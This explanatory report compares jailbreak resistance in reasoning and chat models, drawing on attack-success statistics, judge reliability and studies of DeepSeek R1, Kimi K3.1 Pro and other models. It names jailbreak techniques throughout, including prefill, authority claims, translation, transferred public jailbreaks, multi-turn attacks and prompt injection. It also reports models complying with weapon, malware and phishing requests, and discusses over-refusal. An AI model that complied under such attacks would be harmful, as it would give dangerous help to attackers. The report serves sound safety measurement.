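# How easily reasoning models are jailbroken compared with chat models, and what it costs to secure them for public use

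## What are reasoning models and jailbreaks, and how is resistance measured?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought before giving its final answer, whereas a standard chat model answers at once. Developers train both to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or stealing a password. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers have argued since then about whether the extra thinking makes a model easier or harder to jailbreak. A model that thinks for longer has more chances to recognize that a request is harmful, but it is also more capable, so a successful jailbreak can do more damage.

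### From chat model to reasoning model

To build a chat model, a developer first trains a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In instruction training, the developer trains it on many requests paired with good answers, then has people or another model rate its own answers and adjusts its parameters towards the ones that rate well. Refusal training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with examples in which the model declines and ratings that favour declining. The model learns a tendency to refuse but has no separate set of rules that it must check, so its refusals are most dependable on requests that resemble the training examples.

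Reasoning models need an extra stage of training but not a new kind of network. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and chat models, and noted that developers build the former on top of well-trained versions of the latter. They write a reasoning model's behaviour as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and context C and produces a thinking trace T and an answer A.

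Reasoning models are trained mainly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming exercise many times, and a simple program compares each result with the known answer or runs the code. Correct attempts earn a reward, usually all or nothing, and training makes the steps that led to them more likely, so nobody has to write out the right reasoning. Because the program checks only correctness, this training does not reinforce whatever caution the chat model had, and the developer may need to train it in again.

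Distillation is a cheaper way to make a reasoning model. The developer collects reasoning traces and answers from a strong reasoning model and trains another, usually smaller, model to imitate them. DeepSeek made R1-70B this way from Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B.

Most leading models in late 2026 reason, often with adjustable effort. GPT-5 combined a quick model, gpt-5-main, with gpt-5-thinking in what OpenAI describes as one system. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* lists effort levels for GPT-5.2 from "none" to "xhigh". Comparing a reasoning model with a chat model therefore now often means comparing two settings of one model. This is a better comparison than o1 against GPT-4o, which may differ in size, data and safety work, although two versions under one product name can still differ in training.

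OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that reasoning lets its models follow the company's safety policies and "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules". Whether that holds for reasoning models in general depends a good deal on how researchers measure resistance.

### One harmful request, from input to answer

An input filter, typically a classifier, reads a user's message to a hosted service and labels it allowed or harmful. If a user asks for an email that would trick a payroll clerk into giving up a password, and the filter labels the request harmful, the service can block it before it reaches the model.

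If the message passes, the model begins its thinking trace, where its refusal training takes effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that DeepSeek's R1 models usually refused if they had concluded in the trace that the request was unsafe, and usually complied if they had judged it acceptable or not considered its safety. A standard chat model has no thinking trace and usually refuses straight away.

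The model then writes its answer, and an output filter checks the text and can block it or cut it short. Some services also monitor the model while it runs. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations and can intervene. It lets users whose prompts are caught retry them on a less capable model. OpenAI also lists offline detection, which happens after the conversation, as a layer alongside trained refusals and classifiers. It comes too late to stop this email, but the company can act against the account.

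A reasoning trace can contain harmful content even when the final answer is safe. Zhou and colleagues applied the same safety criteria to R1's traces and answers on a set of jailbreak prompts, and rated 33.2% of the answers safe but only 18.9% of the traces. In some cases the model worked through harmful methods in the trace and refused only at the end. That refusal does little good if the user has already read the trace, so a service that displays traces needs to filter them too. A service that hides or summarises them faces less risk. A downloaded open-weight model comes without any of these filters.

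Jailbreak tests can target the model alone or the whole service, and this affects what their results show. The jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card target the model without its production safeguards, so they do not estimate how often a real user would succeed. Tests of a whole service can miss weaknesses in the model, because a good filter can stop attacks that would have worked on the model alone.

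### Four kinds of attempt

A plain harmful request, such as the payroll request above, is made without any attempt to get past a refusal, so a model that complies has failed without being jailbroken. A simple one-message jailbreak puts the same request in wording that tends to get past a refusal, for example by framing it as fiction or translating it into a less common language. Once somebody has found the wording, other people can copy it without any skill.

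In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation and adapts to each reply, so that no single message has to look alarming. In an automated search, a program generates many variants of the request, scores the model's replies and keeps the ones that work. This requires computing power and, against a hosted service, works only if the operator doesn't notice the large number of queries.

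A model can do well against some of these and badly against others. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of adversarial prompts and, separately, against attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. Attacker models had written the fixed prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were almost certain to score badly, which partly explains the gap between old and new. Half the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't been used to generate training data, to check that the model could also resist an attacker it hadn't trained against. The adaptive test is more informative for a public service because real attackers also try something else when an attempt fails.

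### Two rates, and why both are necessary

The usual measure of weakness is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = attacks that obtain the harmful help sought ÷ attacks tried

Its counterpart for harmless use is the over-refusal rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests wrongly refused ÷ harmless requests tried

Companies often report the share of attacks that fail, which is 100% minus the ASR. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every reply other than a refusal counts as a successful attack, the ASRs are 8.5% and 41%.

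The invented figures below show what goes wrong when a developer looks at one rate alone.

| Invented model | Successful attacks out of 100 (ASR) | Harmless requests refused out of 100 (over-refusal rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 100 (100%) |
| Answers everything | 100 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Cautious | 6 (6%) | 25 (25%) |
| Relaxed | 12 (12%) | 4 (4%) |

The model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR and no use. The choice between the cautious and the relaxed model is harder, and depends on who sends the requests. If a service receives a million requests and a thousand of them are attacks, the cautious model prevents 60 harmful answers and turns away about 210,000 more harmless requests. That might be a fair price where the harm is a biological weapon, and an absurd one where it is a rude joke. (Real over-refusal tests use harmless questions that sound dangerous,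 so refusals in ordinary traffic should be much rarer than this arithmetic implies.)

Real models show the same tension. Of the five models that Zhou and colleagues compared, OpenAI's o3-mini was the safest on a broad set of plain harmful requests, with 70.1% safe responses against 38.8% to 52.9% for the others. It also refused harmless questions most often, rejecting 7.2% of 250, against 2.0% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic reported roughly the reverse for Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, so either figure alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

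ASR also depends on how many attempts and which settings count as one attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published ASRs normally give the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, whether the attacker tried each one once or hundreds of times. In one published comparison it examined, a method scored 89% with 392 sampled responses per request, and its rival scored 31% with one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an attack's best single setting scored 18 to 33 percentage points lower than all the tested settings combined.

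ASR also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some prompts in a widely used set of 160 "harmful" ones ask for tips on adult dating apps or how adult website subscriptions work. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answers such questions sensibly gets a worse ASR.

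### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Experts cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers leave the labelling to a program, the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, build this into the definition. For n harmful requests, a judge J and at most K responses to each:

ASR(J, K) = requests with at least one response that J labels a success ÷ n

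The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight types of attack against three small open-weight models and scored the answers with three judges. Translation into less common languages had the highest ASR under keyword matching, at 96.0%. The same attack's ASR was 62.7% under a classifier and 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, under a language model that followed a written scoring guide. The researchers read the answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

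The scoring guide in question, StrongREJECT, asks the judge whether the answer refuses (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and how specific and how convincing it is (s and c, each from 1 to 5). The score is

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

and Nguyen and colleagues counted a success when z exceeded 0.5. An answer with middling marks of 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while 4 and 3 gives 0.625 and passes. One mark from one judge can thus decide whether a model counts as jailbroken.

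*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second, and mislabeled 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes, respectively. The judge from JailbreakBench, a common benchmark, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged as jailbreaks were real successes.

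*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on more than 6,000 answers and found much lower accuracy, close to chance. HarmBench's classifier, which reached 88.3% on Mu's first set, scored between 45% and 58% on plain requests to two of the models. Part of this gap comes from the sample, because people labelled only the answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That removes the obvious refusals and leaves the cases where judges are most likely to be wrong. The results therefore don't estimate how often judges err overall, but they are a good reason to doubt attacks that generate thousands of answers and stop at the first one the judge flags, since that procedure selects for the judge's mistakes.

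Errors would matter less if they fell equally on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when they do not. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. On average the measured rate is then

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If two systems have the same true attack success rate of 0.5, a judge that is 80% accurate on both can still make one appear much less safe. If the judge's true positive rate is 0.76 and its false positive rate is 0.16 on the first system, the measured attack success rate is 0.46. If those rates are 0.90 and 0.30 on the second system, the measured attack success rate is 0.60.

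Errors by the judge matter when comparing reasoning and chat models, because their answers differ in length and structure. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which the measured attack success rate changed with the length of the answer. A gap of a few points between the two types of model could come from the judge alone, and few studies report the judge's error rate for each model separately. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers quickly, did worse on a jailbreak test than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to its grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real decline.

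### How often, and how bad

Attack success rate (ASR) counts a vague paragraph and a usable set of instructions as one success each. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed against a chat model, with answers that each rate 2 on a harm scale, and 12 of 100 succeed against a reasoning model, with answers that each rate 4. The reasoning model has a lower ASR (12% compared with 20%) but a higher total harm score (48 compared with 40).

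Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, argue that reasoning produces just this trade. They define the harmfulness of a text as a sum over its topics, with each topic's inherent danger f multiplied by the level of detail h:

H = Σ f × h

Expected harm then depends on two quantities that move in opposite directions. One is the share of content the model classifies as safe that people would consider dangerous. Each round of thinking lets the model reclassify some of that content as dangerous, so the share shrinks and fewer attacks succeed. The other is the level of detail, which grows as the model elaborates. The proof is less decisive than it appears because it assumes that reconsideration never adds content to the "safe" region. Zhou and colleagues recorded traces in which R1 identified a danger, but the attack then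 misled it into helping.

Lu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with chat models, pairing o1 with GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ with Qwen2.5 32B, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They measured the share of jailbreak prompts that each model answered instead of refusing. Across three existing attacks, the reasoning model responded less often in eight of the nine comparisons. When only answers with the top harmfulness score of 5 are counted, the reasoning model gave such answers less often in five of the nine, which is too even a split to show a clear pattern.

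To measure severity, they had judges compare answers from the two models in each pair and pick the more harmful and specific one. They reported the reasoning model's wins divided by its losses, counting a draw as half a win and half a loss, so a ratio above 1 means its answers were judged worse. They used their own attack, which nearly always got a response from all six models, so refusals had little effect on the comparison. For o1 against GPT-4o, three judge models gave ratios of 1.12 to 1.46, and human volunteers gave 1.73, or about 63 wins in 100. For R1 against DeepSeek-V3, the ratios were between 1.01 and 1.67. For QwQ, the judge models disagreed, with ratios from 0.77 to 1.11, and the volunteers gave 1.06, which is practically even. The volunteers compared only 150 pairs of answers in all.

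Zhou and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They took only the questions to which both models of a pair had given unsafe answers, and had two scoring models rate how helpful each answer was. R1 and R1-70B generally scored higher than their chat counterparts. In simulated phishing conversations, a grader rated R1's skill at manipulation 2.89 out of 5, against 2.17 for DeepSeek-V3. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the effect varies from pair to pair, but one would expect a model that explains things better to explain harmful things better too.

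*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) showed that a jailbreak may get past a model's refusal but damage its reasoning, so that the attacker receives a detailed, confident answer that is wrong. Defenders can rely less on this damage as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% in Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% in the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

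## How easily do open-weight reasoning models give way to simple prompts?

DeepSeek's R1 was the first reasoning model with near-leading capabilities that anyone could download, and it became the standard example of one that is easy to jailbreak. Much of that reputation rests on one small test that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published on 31 January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that weekend that R1 "failed every single test".

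### Fifty requests from HarmBench

HarmBench is a public set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons and copyright violations. Cisco's team drew 50 of them at random and ran an automated search for a jailbreak on each. The ASR is the share of these requests for which the search found a jailbreak. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero so the results would be repeatable. A program detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

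The team ran the same test on five other models. Only one of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, was a reasoning model.

| Model | Type | Weights | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | open | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | chat | open | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | chat | closed | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | chat | closed | 32 | 64% |
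| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | chat | closed | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | reasoning | closed | 13 | 26% |

The individual scores come from press reports, and some are less reliable than others. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives the figures for Llama and o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives Claude's. TechRadar attributes the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist, so the score must belong to GPT-4o, the only model left. Gemini's 64% is the least certain because its source, HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, also gives Claude 26%. That figure cannot be right if the four models other than R1 and o1 scored between 36% and 96%, as SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*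 reports.

Fifty requests is a small sample, but a perfect score on it still means a good deal. If R1's true ASR is p, the chance that all 50 attacks succeed is p^50. Setting that chance to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound:

p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.94

So this attack's true success rate against R1 on HarmBench requests was very probably at least 94%. This bound does not apply to other attacks or other kinds of request.

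The sample also doesn't show that R1 was weaker than Llama 3.1 405B. Llama resisted two requests and R1 resisted none. If the two models were equally weak, R1 would have been as likely as Llama to be the one that resisted each of those two requests, and there would be a one in four chance that Llama was the one both times. Futurism noted at the time that Llama had "flunked almost as badly", but most headlines were about DeepSeek.

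Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's cheaper training methods had weakened R1's safety, and listed reinforcement learning, having the model check its own reasoning, and distillation. But Llama 3.1 405B did practically as badly without any reasoning training, and o1-preview did best despite having plenty. Attacks succeeded on average 63% of the time against the two reasoning models and 70.5% against the four chat models, and the differences within each group are far larger than that gap. Distillation is also an odd item on the list, because DeepSeek used it to make smaller models out of the full R1.

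Cisco sells the kind of guardrails its report recommends, and it left the details of its search method to a later post, so nobody could repeat the test from the report alone. Neither point makes the 100% result implausible, but the test is much better evidence that R1 was weak than of why it was weak.

### R1 beside its closest relatives

A fairer test of reasoning compares each reasoning model with the chat model most like it. Zhou and colleagues compared R1 with V3, a chat model that DeepSeek built on the same pretrained network, and R1-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, the chat model it is based on. They also tested o3-mini, a small proprietary reasoning model from OpenAI, to see how far the open models trailed it in safety.

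Their broadest benchmark, AirBench, has 5,694 harmful requests in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. Three more benchmarks cover cybersecurity: 377 requests for help with known attack techniques, 500 tasks in which the model could write or run harmful code, and 200 simulated conversations in which it could try to phish a victim played by another model. None of these four benchmarks disguises its requests. A fifth, from the WildGuard collection, consists of jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers. In every row of the table, a higher score means safer behavior.

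| Share of safe results (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | R1-70B (distilled from R1) | V3 (chat) | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Cyberattack techniques | 27.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Harmful code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Jailbreak prompts resisted (100% minus ASR) | 17.9 | 25.4 | 15.4 | 26.1 | 43.4 |

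R1 was far less safe than o3-mini on the cybersecurity tests. R1 attempted phishing in every conversation, and o3-mini in one out of 20. o3-mini usually refused at the outset, and in some of the conversations where it did begin an attack, it later recognised the problem and stopped. On jailbreak prompts the gap narrows to about 17 percentage points, and o3-mini gave way more than half the time. o3-mini also reasons, and it was safer than both chat models on every row, so reasoning does not prevent a model from being comparatively safe.

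The distilled model, R1-70B, did worse than the Llama model it came from on all four sets of plain requests, by between 4 and 27 points. Within AirBench, R1-70B was more than 20 points less safe than Llama on security risks and "operational misuses", but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning damaged refusals that Meta had trained into Llama, and cite earlier work in which fine-tuning unintentionally made a model less safe.

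They also write that distillation reduced safety in all the safety tests, but their own jailbreak results contradict this. R1-70B resisted more of the jailbreak prompts than Llama did, and R1 resisted more than V3, by about 8 points for one pair and 11 for the other. Neither R1-70B nor R1 was safe, but these results are the opposite of what is usually said about R1. The 26.1% for R1 is lower than the 33.2% in the study's comparison of traces and answers, so the two figures must come from different scoring or different subsets.

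Even on plain requests, the comparison between R1 and V3 is mixed. R1 was 13 points safer than V3 on AirBench, but 7 points less safe on cyberattack techniques and 33 points less safe on harmful code. In the code tests that involve social engineering, it scored more than 50 points below V3. R1 was also more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a model's real instructions by planting extra ones in the text it receives. Instructions planted directly in the user's message worked 34.7% of the time on R1 and 26.5% on V3. They worked 33.7% of the time on R1-70B and 15.8% on Llama.

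Siva Reddy, who studied R1 with a research group shortly after its release, judged it more harshly. *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents* (Reddy, 2025) compares R1 with V3 and Google's chat model Gemma on plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak. R1 gave more unsafe answers than the others, and the difference was especially large for biological and chemical weapons. In one reasoning trace about ransomware, R1 identified a serious crime, noted that the user still wanted the steps, and gave them with a warning.

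These findings don't strictly conflict with Zhou's. AirBench spreads its requests over hundreds of categories, many of them much milder than weapons, so a model can improve on average while getting worse on the most dangerous requests. The public would then be worse off even though the model's average score had improved.

Reddy attributed R1's weakness to its training. V3 and Gemma went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model what to decline, while R1, according to Reddy, "just goes through the RL training". That is too simple, since Cisco says R1 was made by adding a supervised stage to a model trained purely by reinforcement learning. But R1 could plausibly have had less training in what to decline than V3, and if so, a comparison between them reflects that difference as well as the effect of reasoning.

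### Better refusals, the same weakness to simple attacks

Open-weight models now refuse plain harmful requests far more reliably than R1 did. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists the benchmark as saturated when researchers put its 400 requests to models directly, so it no longer separates good models from bad ones. The models start to fail when someone adds even a simple attack.

The clearest case is a later DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when asked directly. FAR.AI then tried three attacks that required no machine learning expertise, and each succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

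| Type of attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Overall ASR | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 0% | – |
| Public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| Claim of special authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Prefill, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

The most telling result is that a jailbreak already shared on social media for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek had either not tried to fix this public weakness or had tried and failed. The same text works on one request after another, so an attacker needs to copy it only once. V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

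FAR.AI ran all these attacks through DeepSeek's official service, and any filters DeepSeek had placed around the model did not stop the attacks. DeepSeek could still add filters to its own service, but not to copies people have already downloaded. Those copies will remain vulnerable unless their users retrain them.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports similar results to DeepSeek's for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% when attackers used the same short prefill every time. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 allow help with developing cyber exploits, based on tests by American and British government institutes. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study for Cisco,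 tested eight open-weight models with single-message and multi-turn attacks and found weaknesses in all of them.

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much safer in a test without jailbreaks. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models working as agents with access to tools. Each agent ran five times per request in a sandbox with no internet connection. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, at 8.4%. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest at 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%. Kimi would seem fairly safe from this ranking alone, but a few lines of prefilled text are enough to make it comply with almost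 any request.

Attackers can sometimes succeed by repeating a request. Counting a request as a failure if the model complied in any of its five runs raises the average failure rate from 15% to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash's rate from 44.2% to 68.3%. If each of M3.1 Flash's runs had an independent 44.2% chance of failure, its rate would have reached about 95%, so the model evidently refuses some requests every time and others only some of the time.

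Arena also compared agents by what they did first. Those that called a tool straight away complied in 26.9% of runs, and those that began with text complied in only 2.1%. The first step may simply reflect a decision the model has already made, since a model that is about to refuse has little reason to call a tool. The gap therefore doesn't prove that thinking first makes a model safer. Starting with an action is also dangerous because a refusal can come too late. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after it had already acted.

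### Putting open and proprietary models on one scale

Until recently, buyers had few public figures for comparing models' safeguards. In July 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complained that hundreds of public benchmarks measured what models can do, but there was "almost nothing systematic" on whether they are safe. Developers mostly ran safety tests privately, against their own standards.

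The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a public index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five tests. Four adapt public benchmarks, and the company wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical and biological weapons, and leaves out matters of judgement like bias. Each model gets harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. A model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

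The company runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, and tests proprietary ones through their developers' services, with whatever filters those include. This is the right design for measuring risk, because a determined attacker would download the open model and run it without filters, but could not remove the ones around a proprietary service. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) likewise distinguishes closed models, which typically rely on external defences, from open ones, which must depend mainly on the safeguards their developers trained into them.

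For the same reason, the index cannot show whether an open model is inherently easier to jailbreak than a proprietary one. A proprietary service may score higher because its model is better at refusing or because its filter caught the requests first. Artificial Analysis also ranks open-weight models separately, which avoids this problem because none of them has a filter.

Filters can also distort scores when a benchmark treats blocked prompts inconsistently. On the original leaderboard for FORTRESS, one of the public benchmarks that the index adapts, Scale Labs gives a harm score of zero when the provider's filter blocks a harmful prompt, but does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. Under those rules, a service that blocked every prompt would get a perfect score for both safety and usefulness. Any comparison of open and proprietary models should penalize a filter's mistakes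 in the same way as a model's.

### Reasoning, or little investment in safety?

In its report, Cisco attributed R1's failure to the model's training methods. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, gave a simpler explanation in a WIRED interview quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. He said R1 might have been cheaper to build, but "the investment has perhaps not gone into" safety and security.

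Most of the evidence favours Sampath's account, provided that investment means work on resisting jailbreaks and not the size of the training budget. Meta had plenty of money when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, but the model still gave way on 48 of 50 requests. Reasoning models also now differ from one another in jailbreak resistance much more than R1 differed from V3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, covers four proprietary models that can reason, and estimates that an attacker could find a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. For the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. In a public contest in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded successful attacks in 0.3% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and in 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 22 other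 models in between.

Some of that spread comes from filters, which are also a form of investment, but they leave the model itself unchanged. They don't explain the twelvefold range among the open-weight models in Arena's test. Being proprietary doesn't make a service safe, either. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

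Chat models showed a similar pattern before reasoning models existed. Reddy's group searched for short pieces of text that would jailbreak a model whatever the request. For Vicuna, a chat model trained only to imitate example answers, they found such text within a few steps and reached an ASR of 60%. For models that had also learned from human preferences, such text was very hard to find and did not transfer from one model to another. Reddy was unsure whether the preference training or the extensive attack testing that those models also went through made them more resistant, but both are safety work.

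Reasoning may still make models less safe. The best evidence that it does is the drop in safety from Llama 3.3 to R1-70B on plain requests, since the two models share a starting point and DeepSeek added only the distilled reasoning. But R1-70B both learned to reason and went through fine-tuning that did nothing to preserve its refusals, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A researcher could separate them by training a second copy of Llama on the same amount of non-reasoning text. The cause would be fine-tuning if that copy lost as much safety as R1-70B, and reasoning if it lost much less. Training a third copy on reasoning traces together with examples of refusals would show how much of the loss a developer could avoid that way.

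Comparing R1 with V3 is less useful for this purpose, because DeepSeek may have given them different amounts of safety training. Comparing models from different companies, such as R1 and o1-preview, is even less useful. The cleanest comparison is between one model with its reasoning switched on and the same model with it switched off, which requires no new training.

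## Is the same model easier to jailbreak when it reasons?

Whether reasoning makes a model easier to jailbreak depends on the model and the attack. Researchers who switched reasoning on in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models usually found them somewhat easier to jailbreak. Cisco found the reverse for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which was jailbroken about half as often in long conversations when it reasoned. Neither result holds for reasoning models in general, and many of the comparisons cited on either side change something besides the reasoning.

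### What each comparison leaves uncontrolled

A comparison isolates the effect of reasoning only if nothing else differs. No published test quite meets this standard, but some come much closer than others.

| Comparison, best first | What can differ besides reasoning |
|---|---|
| One model with reasoning on and off | How much safety training each mode received, hidden instructions that the service adds, how the judge handles longer outputs |
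| Two models from one family | All of the above, plus training data, total safety work, size and specialty |
| Models from different developers | All of the above, plus the underlying network and any filters around it |

A variant of the on/off design compares one model at different effort levels. The model reasons at every level above the lowest, so this test mainly measures the effect of more reasoning rather than the effect of turning reasoning on.

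Even comparing the same model with thinking on and off can mislead. If a developer did most of its refusal training with thinking on, the model may refuse less with thinking off because it had less refusal training in that mode. Both tests also need the same judge and the same number of attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated harmful requests without changing them, the attack success rate was 100% under a judge that checked for refusal phrases and 50% under a stricter one. That 50-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between reasoning and chat models.

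Comparing two models from one family shows what happens when a developer turns a chat model into a reasoning model, including any damage the extra training did to its refusals. This helps someone choosing between two products, but it doesn't show the owner of one model whether to leave thinking on.

Comparisons between models from different developers mostly reflect differences between the developers rather than the effect of reasoning. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of automated tests, scores resistance to jailbreaks from 0 to 100. Compared with the chat model GPT-4o, which scores 51.4, reasoning would seem to make almost no difference in DeepSeek-R1 (51.8) but a large one in GPT-5 (90.2).

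### Three pairs of related models

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison within model families. It tests DeepSeek's V3 against R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B against QwQ-32B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B against Nemotron Super 49B, a reasoning model that Nvidia derived from Llama. The security testing tool garak ran 35 probes, each testing one type of attack, on each of the six models, for a total of 210 evaluations. It sampled each probe three times per model.

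The reasoning models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 42.51%, and the chat models 45.53%. The reasoning model had the lower average in the DeepSeek pair (34.9% against 39.1%) and the Llama pair (53.5% against 58.6%), while the two Qwen models were nearly equal (39.1% against 38.8%). However, these averages combine large effects in opposite directions.

| Type of attack | Probes | Chat models' ASR (%) | Reasoning models' ASR (%) | Difference (points) |
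|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tree search for a jailbreak | 1 | 30.8 | 63.0 | +32.1 |
| Text appended to the request | 1 | 7.7 | 29.9 | +22.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks shared online | 17 | 37.6 | 41.5 | +3.9 |
| Getting the model to output terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4 | 53.2 | +3.8 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4 | 58.2 | −9.2 |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4 | 65.5 | −18.9 |
| Getting the model to output code that attacks a web page's visitors | 4 | 33.1 | 4.4 | −28.7 |

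The reasoning models' small overall advantage depends on how these rows are weighted. Role-play jailbreaks make up almost half of the probes, while the tree search makes up only one in 35. If all seven types count equally, the order reverses, with an average of 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the chat models. Choosing the correct weighting would require knowing how often real attackers use each method.

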